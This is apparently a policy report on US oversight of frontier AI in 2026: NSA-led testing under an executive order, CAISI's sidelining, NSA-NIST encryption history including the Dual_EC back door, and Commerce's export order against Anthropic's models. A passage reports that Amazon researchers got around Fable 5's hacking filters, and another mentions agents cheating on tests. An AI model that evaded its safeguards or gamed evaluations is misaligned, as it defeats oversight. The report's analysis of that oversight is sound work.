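In June 2026, Trump gave the NSA a leading part in testing AI models for hacking ability. Under Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models, which means comparing them on a standard set of tests. The three bodies also had to work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can offer the government up to 30 days of early access to models that meet it.

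Before deciding which models are covered, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The Federal Register text requires the agencies to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, while they build the tests, but does not name Commerce among those to be consulted on the decision. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn why its model is covered.

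Trump gave the NSA further testing work in NSPM-11, a White House memorandum. He told the Defense Department, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by early October. He also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Unlike section 3(a), which concerns models that companies want to sell to everyone, these instructions concern AI that the security agencies use themselves.

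### The dispute over who leads

CAISI was already unsettled when the dispute became public. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026. Officials reportedly pushed him out after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

On 8 May, three days after CAISI announced its new agreements, it removed the announcement from its website. Gold reported that the White House had requested the removal because the announcement would conflict with the executive order that Trump was about to sign.

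*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was privately proposing a new centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to evaluate AI models. The Commerce Department already had such a centre. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) describes a sharp split between Commerce officials and national security aides, which one source called a "knife fight".

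The executive order favoured the security side, though it did not create the new intelligence centre. A week after Trump signed it, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's view that the order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that a new group would do work CAISSI was already doing.

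Accounts differ on how far the White House sidelined the centre. The Journal expected it to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gold reported in August that the White House had barred the centre even from meeting with other agencies, which would have made it hard to chair TRAINS. Most of these details come from unnamed officials who had taken sides in the dispute, but anyone can see that the published evaluations stopped.

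Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Defense One reported that by late August the NSA was taking a key role in the new voluntary testing programme, though the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

On 4 October, Trump put Clayton in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. A few days earlier, Trump had said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive's *White House* page. The report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

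Clayton's appointment means that an intelligence official will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. One person with the president's backing might settle arguments between agencies faster, but Clayton also runs the office where Cairncross wanted to put the testing centre.

CAISSI has since moved closer to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some observers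 think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that he could interfere with its findings.

### Budget and staff

Congress has made slow progress on proposals to give CAISSI more money.

| Date | Budget or staff |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | Congress provided up to $10 million |
| June 2026 | A House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 |
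| June 2026 | The bill's sponsor proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment |
| August 2026 | CNN put annual funding at under $15 million and staff at about 30 |
| November 2026 | The Associated Press put annual funding at $10 million |

CNN may have counted the same loan money as IFP did. The bill would also write the centre into law, so a president could not abolish it with a memo. The committee backed the bill unanimously, but its sponsor, Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the money is authorised, Congress must vote separately each year to spend it.

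A fair comparison with the NSA is impossible because its budget is secret. The UK AI Security Institute has about three times as many staff as CAISI.

### The arguments for the NSA and for a civilian lead

Supporters of the NSA can point to its knowledge of real attacks. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend secret American ones, so they are well placed to judge whether a model's hacking would work outside a laboratory. They already have clearances and secure buildings, which CAISI would need years to match. Keeping an unreleased model in a few well-guarded places also gives spies fewer chances to steal it.

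The NSA's expertise is strongest in hacking. AI companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which Uren notes are not the agency's speciality, and the Energy Department holds most nuclear secrets. An NSA-led system would still have to borrow experts, as TRAINS does. Some officials told Gold that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work, and others in the administration consider CAISI the only body with the right staff for it.

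A civilian tester can also publish more. In a June letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise but asked for CAISSI's research to continue in public where possible. For example, the centre had found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and businesses could use that finding when choosing which AI to buy. Outside researchers can also check published work and improve on it.

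Companies and foreign governments may trust a standards institute more readily than a spy agency. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a model good at finding software flaws could be useful for its own spying. Its analysts might report such a model's abilities honestly but still prefer that few people hear about them.

However, the events of June weaken the case for a civilian lead. The White House stopped CAISSI's publications with an instruction, so being civilian did not make the centre independent. Critics can also fairly say that a body with about 30 staff and no permanent director is not equipped to run national testing. Congress could fix much of this by giving the centre an adequate budget and a legal duty to publish what it safely can.

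Budd wants the NSA and CAISSI to work together, and Uren thinks that intelligence agencies should contribute to testing without controlling all of it. The nuclear classifier supports their view. The NNSA supplied the classified knowledge and checked the results, but it did not need to run Anthropic's safeguards or take charge of testing for other dangers. Testing for hacking could work the same way, with the NSA writing and grading the classified tests while CAISSI deals with the companies, combines the results with those for other dangers and publishes a summary.

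### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the threshold and judging models against it. If the NSA overlooked a method of attack in its tests, its verdict on every model would contain the same mistake. A developer could not easily challenge the verdict without seeing the tests, and the public would not know about the mistake.

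The order's wording supports only part of this criticism. The NSA shares the job of building the tests with the Treasury and CISA. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase is ambiguous and could literally mean setting the threshold. The Federation takes it to cover decisions about individual models as well, while Budd's letter describes it as the power to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Elsewhere, the order tells developers to ask "the Federal Government", rather than the NSA, whether their models are covered. The framework that officials finished in August may settle the question, but they have not published it.

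The Federation's underlying worry holds whichever reading is right, because no one outside the government is required to check the tests and the officials whom the NSA director consults have no veto. CISA and CAISSI have people who could catch technical errors, so the Federation goes too far when it claims that no one with the expertise is available. But those people can catch errors only if the NSA shows them enough information, and they cannot overrule the agency.

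The Federation would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that do long-term work for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would evaluate the models, and government agencies would make the final decision. The government already uses a similar system to approve cloud computing services.

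An extra assessment would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before its first release to outside partners. The Federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. But those contracts also make the centres less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

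Assessors from the Energy Department's laboratories would be further removed from the NSA, and many already have clearances and experience with TRAINS. They could save time by checking a sample of decisions instead of every model. The government could then publish how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA without revealing any test questions.

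## How an intelligence agency helped write public encryption standards

The NSA was advising a civilian agency on technical standards decades before it tested any AI model. Since the 1970s it has helped the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, choose encryption methods that protect bank transfers, medical records and other private data. The NSA is expert in encryption, but it also breaks encryption to spy on foreign targets, so it can gain from a weak standard. It helped make the design of NIST's first encryption standard stronger than outsiders realised. But it very probably hid a back door, a secret way to defeat the protection, in a later standard.

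### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that without this protection, a thief who tapped the line could copy the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty.

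The National Bureau of Standards wanted an encryption standard that anyone could use. It asked the public for proposals in 1973 and 1974 and asked the NSA to help judge their quality, according to a 1978 summary by the Senate Intelligence Committee. IBM proposed a method, the NSA reviewed it, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles a message with a secret 56-bit key, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An earlier IBM design had a 128-bit key, and the first proposal for DES had 64 bits. The NSA wanted 56. In VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisers, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten found no technical reason for the cut from 64 to 56 bits, since the shorter key did not make encryption any faster. Steve Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer,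 pointed out that a shorter key made DES easier to build with 1970s chips. That may help explain the drop from 128 bits, but it explains the drop from 64 to 56 less well.

In 1998 EFF, a digital-rights group, showed how weak the key had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found the right key in 56 hours. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second. The search was shorter than average because it covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying them all would have taken about nine and a half days. A 64-bit key would have had 256 times as many possibilities, and trying them all would have taken the same machine more than six years.

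Intelligence services with larger budgets could presumably have built such a machine much earlier. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who also worked on the 2014 review, roughly estimated that 56 bits stopped being enough in 1977, the year the bureau adopted DES. NIST decided in 2013 that even 80 bits were inadequate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each bit of key length adds a year and a half of safety, so a key 24 bits shorter would have become inadequate 36 years earlier.

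The rest of the design was much stronger than critics thought. DES contains eight tables, known as S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables protected DES from differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics did not publish until 1990. Many critics had suspected a back door because somebody had changed the tables without explaining why.

In this attack, a codebreaker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes key bits into a message using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If *a* and *b* are parts of two messages and *k* is part of the key, then (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The key cancels out, so the codebreaker can follow the difference between the messages into the S-boxes without knowing the key. Badly chosen S-boxes turn certain differences into predictable results, which eventually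 reveal the key. Against the S-boxes in DES, the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. According to Lipner, IBM's earlier design with its original S-boxes was weaker against this attack than a good 56-bit cipher, despite its 128-bit key.

IBM and the NSA have both taken credit for the S-boxes. Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it, with technical advice from the NSA. Dickie George, a senior NSA official, told a conference in 2011 that his agency "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). Coppersmith and George agree that the changes made DES safer. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret because they would have revealed a technique the United States could use against other countries' codes.

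Outsiders could still study DES itself, because the bureau published the whole method. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* quotes the view that DES "did more to galvanize the field of cryptanalysis than anything else". Anyone could work out the number of keys on the day of publication, and critics complained about it for 20 years, but it took outsiders 13 years to learn what the S-boxes were for.

### The 1987 Act and the 1989 agreement

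In 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that put the NSA's director in charge of the security of all US information systems. According to an internal memo in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the NSA "engineered" the directive, which took this work away from the bureau.

Congress returned this authority to the bureau in the Computer Security Act of 1987. Under the act, the bureau writes the standards that protect sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers, drawing on the NSA's advice where appropriate, and the secretary of commerce issues them. Only the president can overrule the secretary, and must promptly tell two congressional committees when doing so.

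In March 1989 the NSA's director and NIST's acting director signed an agreement on how to carry out the Act, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *COMMERCE DEPARTMENT TO PROTECT SENSITIVE INFORMATION* (1989). They set up a working group of three members from each agency to review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a dispute in 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

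Milton Socolar, of the congressional audit office, told a House subcommittee that the agreement gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989), he objected that the NSA could now ask the president to block a standard before the secretary issued it and without Congress hearing about it. NIST replied that the working group would look only at proposals for new research, but Socolar thought the NSA could still hold up projects that NIST wanted. He conceded that the agreement did not legally bind the secretary, who might yet take firm control. The two agencies replaced the agreement in 2010. The new version still has the working group review techniques before publication, but Felten thought it fitted the law better.

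In the early 1990s the NSA and the FBI promoted encryption devices that the government could unlock with a court order. NIST held part of the master key and issued a standard for the devices that left out the classified encryption method. Companies and some members of Congress were able to fight the plan because officials had openly announced that the government would have access, and the plan eventually failed.

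### The Dual_EC random number generator

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. A random number generator starts with a small amount of real randomness, such as tiny variations in a computer's hardware, and uses it to produce a long series of numbers. It calculates each output from a secret internal number, then replaces that number with a new one.

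Dual_EC, a generator that the NSA contributed, does this with two public constants, *P* and *Q*. Both are points on an elliptic curve. Such points are easy to multiply by whole numbers, but working backwards from the result to find the multiplier is practically impossible. If the secret number is *s*, the generator calculates its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*.

The danger is that whoever chooses the constants can also choose a hidden number *d* that connects them, so that *P* = *dQ*. That person can take an output, recover *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

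*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, and from it every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities almost instantly. The numbers still look unpredictable to anyone who does not know *d*.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes experiments on real software for secure web connections. Some *d* always connects the two constants, but nobody has published the one for the official pair, so the researchers substituted constants whose *d* they knew. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they broke connections made by one of the security company RSA's products in under three seconds. Breaking connections took about an hour for a version of that product in another programming language, and up to three hours for Microsoft's software. The experiments show that the back door would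 work in practice for anyone who knew the official *d*, but not that the NSA knew it.

### Warnings that NIST did not act on

NIST had several chances to stop Dual_EC. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence a public key with a matching private key. He said the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing *Q* and had forbidden him to discuss that method publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and in an early draft Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to check his section on them.

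By 2005, members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard, including NIST, knew that a back door was possible. The NSA replied that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST let users generate their own constants but advised against it, and only products that used the NSA's constants could get government certification.

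In 2006 academics showed that the generator's outputs were also slightly biased. NIST could have fixed this by having it release fewer bits each time, which would have closed the back door too. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard in June without it.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard. A NIST employee told the 2014 reviewers that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

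In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, which it withdrew in April 2014. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products.

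In 2014 George, the official who had spoken about DES, defended the agency by saying that the NSA had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose such a slow generator. That is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA and the certification rule. Three years earlier he had said of DES, "I don't think we were good enough to sneak things in" without outside experts noticing. Outside experts did notice the problem with Dual_EC, but NIST, which had the authority to remove it, left it in place for more than six years.

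How much damage Dual_EC did is uncertain. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that few people used it because experts had long distrusted it. More than 50 certified products included it, but their users did not necessarily switch it on. RSA's customers were an exception because they got it by default.

### The 2014 review

NIST asked its outside advisory committee, the VCAT, to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the computer scientist Edward Felten. Felten concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment" and that a back door was highly likely. NIST's own staff blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, poor records of who had raised which problem, and a closed group that dismissed outside criticism.

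The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where possible, and seek the NSA's advice only if NIST could assess and reject it. Lipner suggested that NIST could use a classified NSA evaluation of a standard, but should also publish an unclassified evaluation that reaches consistent results. Preneel wanted a public record of every NSA comment and, ideally, an end to NIST's legal duty to consult the agency.

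The review had limits. The NSA sent nobody to the experts' main meeting, and Preneel, who had not seen the original documents, could not say whether NIST had been complicit. According to NIST, it wrote the committee's recommendations into its procedures, which it completed in March 2016. It also began to require that its standards name the NSA wherever the agency was a contributor or author. But the agreement between the two agencies was still the same when NIST published a revised draft of the procedures, according to the blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*.

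### The post-quantum competition

NIST's next big project was to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. In December 2016 it invited proposals from anyone in the world. It had run similar competitions before, including the one that produced the successor to DES, and the 2014 reviewers considered them NIST's best work.

Researchers submitted 82 proposals by the November 2017 deadline, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It published the designs, and the entrants and other cryptographers spent years trying to break them. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, chose four winners in July 2022, and published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

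Some attacks came very late. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, only weeks after NIST had picked SIKE for further study, two Belgian researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. Thousands of people could have found the SIKE flaw during the previous five years, so surviving public scrutiny does not prove that a method is safe. But the attackers could publish their results and anyone could check them, which made it hard for NIST to ignore the problem the way it had with Dual_EC.

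The NSA gave NIST comments but did not enter a design, and NIST says that it made the choices itself. The NSA has since told operators of secret government networks to adopt two of the winning methods, which would be reckless if it knew of a flaw that rivals might find. Bernstein, who helped design several of the entries, was not satisfied with NIST's account and sued in 2022 for records of NIST's dealings with the NSA. Even if the NSA had more influence than NIST admits, it would have had trouble repeating Dual_EC. Kyber, the main winning method for exchanging keys, has no fixed constants like *P* and *Q* for an insider to choose. It generates the equivalent values afresh for each key, by a public procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 do not affect the new standards.

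### What carries over to AI testing

CAISI, the civilian AI tester within NIST, is in much the same position as NIST's cryptographers were in 2005. It has a small staff, and its security partner, the NSA, knows far more about part of the subject. The NSA also now decides which frontier models count as covered. The history of Dual_EC suggests that officials should ask whether anyone else would notice a wrong verdict and could act on it, rather than whether they trust the NSA's verdicts.

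DES is a reason not to reject secret advice entirely. If the bureau had accepted only changes that it could explain in public, it might have rejected the better S-boxes. Lipner's suggestion would let civilian testers use secret advice without depending on it entirely. For example, if the NSA found that a model was dangerously good at hacking, CAISI could run its own unclassified test and publish whether the results agreed. If they didn't, officials would at least know to look for a mistake.

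Open competition is much harder to copy for AI. Anyone could download the post-quantum designs and spend years attacking them, but outsiders cannot see a classified test or an unreleased model. The government gets at most 30 days of early access to a model.

After a company releases a model, outside researchers can look for dangers that the NSA missed, though they must first get around the public version's safeguards. But if the NSA wrongly judges a model to be dangerous and the company holds it back, outsiders cannot test it to discover the error.

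Parts of the process could still be public. NIST could invite researchers to attack its methods for running and scoring tests, using harmless questions and models that anyone can download. They might find that an agent can cheat or that the scoring rewards lucky guesses. People outside the NSA with security clearances, such as the assessors the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would still need to check the secret questions.

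## Deciding whether a model may be released

No federal law sets out how the US government should decide whether a company may release an AI model. Since June 2026 the government has influenced releases in two ways. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary process in which companies show officials their most capable models before release. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which normally governs sales of goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use. Companies in the voluntary process now know that the government may also compel them.

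### The voluntary process

Under section 3(b) of the order, a company that is still developing a model can ask whether the model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, but must first consult the head of CISA, among others. CISA is currently in a poor position to argue with the NSA. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

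If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials had planned on 90 days, and the cut was critical to winning over sceptical companies, according to press coverage cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The company and the government also choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

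In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say. The order sets no deadline for public release. It also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners keep their head start. Just Security points out that a model could stay with the government and its partners indefinitely. A large bank that is a trusted partner might spend months repairing its software with a model that a small bank cannot buy.

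Section 3(c) states that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes this as explicitly barring mandatory licensing, but the wording is narrower. Officials cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce therefore did not violate section 3(c) when it turned to export law, although many readers thought Trump had just ruled this out.

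### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

Trump gave officials 60 days to work out the details, and on 3 August the White House said they had finished on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Unlike the tests and the threshold, the framework was not classified, but an unnamed official said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it "to everyone".

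The non-profit group Protect Democracy quotes that remark in its *Complaint* (2026). It asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It wants the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the legal authority for the process, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The group argues that without these records Congress cannot oversee the process and companies left out cannot find out why.

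By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did supply an index of the 30 records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

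- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The messages are the best public evidence that the process is in use. They also show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The draft order may contain some legal reasoning, since it reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. But a president cannot give himself new power over companies by signing an order, and the government has not publicly named a law that authorises the process.

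The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets, which by law covers only properly classified records. Its use of the exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody has classified all or part of the framework since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the point by early November.

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from companies' confidential customer lists. A public list could also show hackers where to look for a powerful model. Publishing the rules for choosing partners would carry much less risk. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups have asked the White House to release the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the conservative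 Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and separate AI filters blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

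According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

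At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, lost that access within days of Anthropic offering it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

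On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss which other organisations, including foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

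By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. These promises go further than section 3(b), under which companies need only offer access.

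### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including one of its own small, cheap models.

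Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, and Commerce did not publish its own evidence. But the outcome of the dispute fits Anthropic's account better. The new filter targeted one technique, and Anthropic had already warned that people would probably find others. If officials had believed that any such bypass turned Fable into a weapon, they would have had little reason to accept such a narrow fix. However, they may have valued the wider promises of access and testing more than the filter. They also had a reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI companies.

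### "Is informed" letters

Exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, Commerce tells a particular company that it needs one for particular transactions, starting immediately. Commerce does not consult the public or publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent many of these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules. The method makes sense when a shipment could leave tomorrow and a public warning would encourage the buyer to hurry.

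The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The first is a power Congress gave Commerce to put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The second is Commerce's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

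Commerce applied these powers to Fable and Mythos in several new ways. For the first time, it treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not one. And it restricted people of every foreign nationality, while the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries.

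The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether Commerce already had that power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the legal basis "plausible". He thought export law fitted the weights best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. An expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* objected that export laws are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products".

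An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### How the NSA lost access to Mythos

The order came from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. CAISI, the department's testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards during the dispute. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. There is no public account of whether anyone asked the researchers for their opinion before Lutnick signed the first letter.

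The Defense Department had no known formal part in the decision. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to break with Anthropic in a separate dispute over military contracts. But Nextgov reported that the NSA, part of his department, was using the latest version of Mythos and was among those affected. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries.

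Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals, and the NSA employs US citizens, so the agency probably lost access because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. If so, a civilian department accidentally interrupted an intelligence agency's work while trying to keep the model away from foreign intelligence services. The NSA may have been among the trusted partners that regained access on 26 June, but the government has not published the list.

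### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it instead offered them to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release, but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

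Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI cooperated partly because it wanted a say in the framework that officials were still writing. But it had also just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, which very likely affected its decision. Because OpenAI agreed, Commerce did not have to send a letter, and customers who objected to the delay had no official order to challenge in court.

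### How an ordinary export licence works

The US government already has a procedure for settling disagreements between civilian and security agencies about exports of dual-use technology. President Clinton established it in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995. Companies apply to the Commerce Department, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments can review any application. If the departments disagree, the dispute moves up through committees of increasingly senior officials.

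| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce checks the application and sends it to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or refusal | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
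| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president decides | 5 days to appeal |

These periods add up to 90 days, although the count can be paused, for example while a company answers questions. A department that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection, so it cannot block a sale by doing nothing. Only the departments can use this appeals process, but under Commerce's regulations a company facing refusal normally gets the reasons and 20 days to reply.

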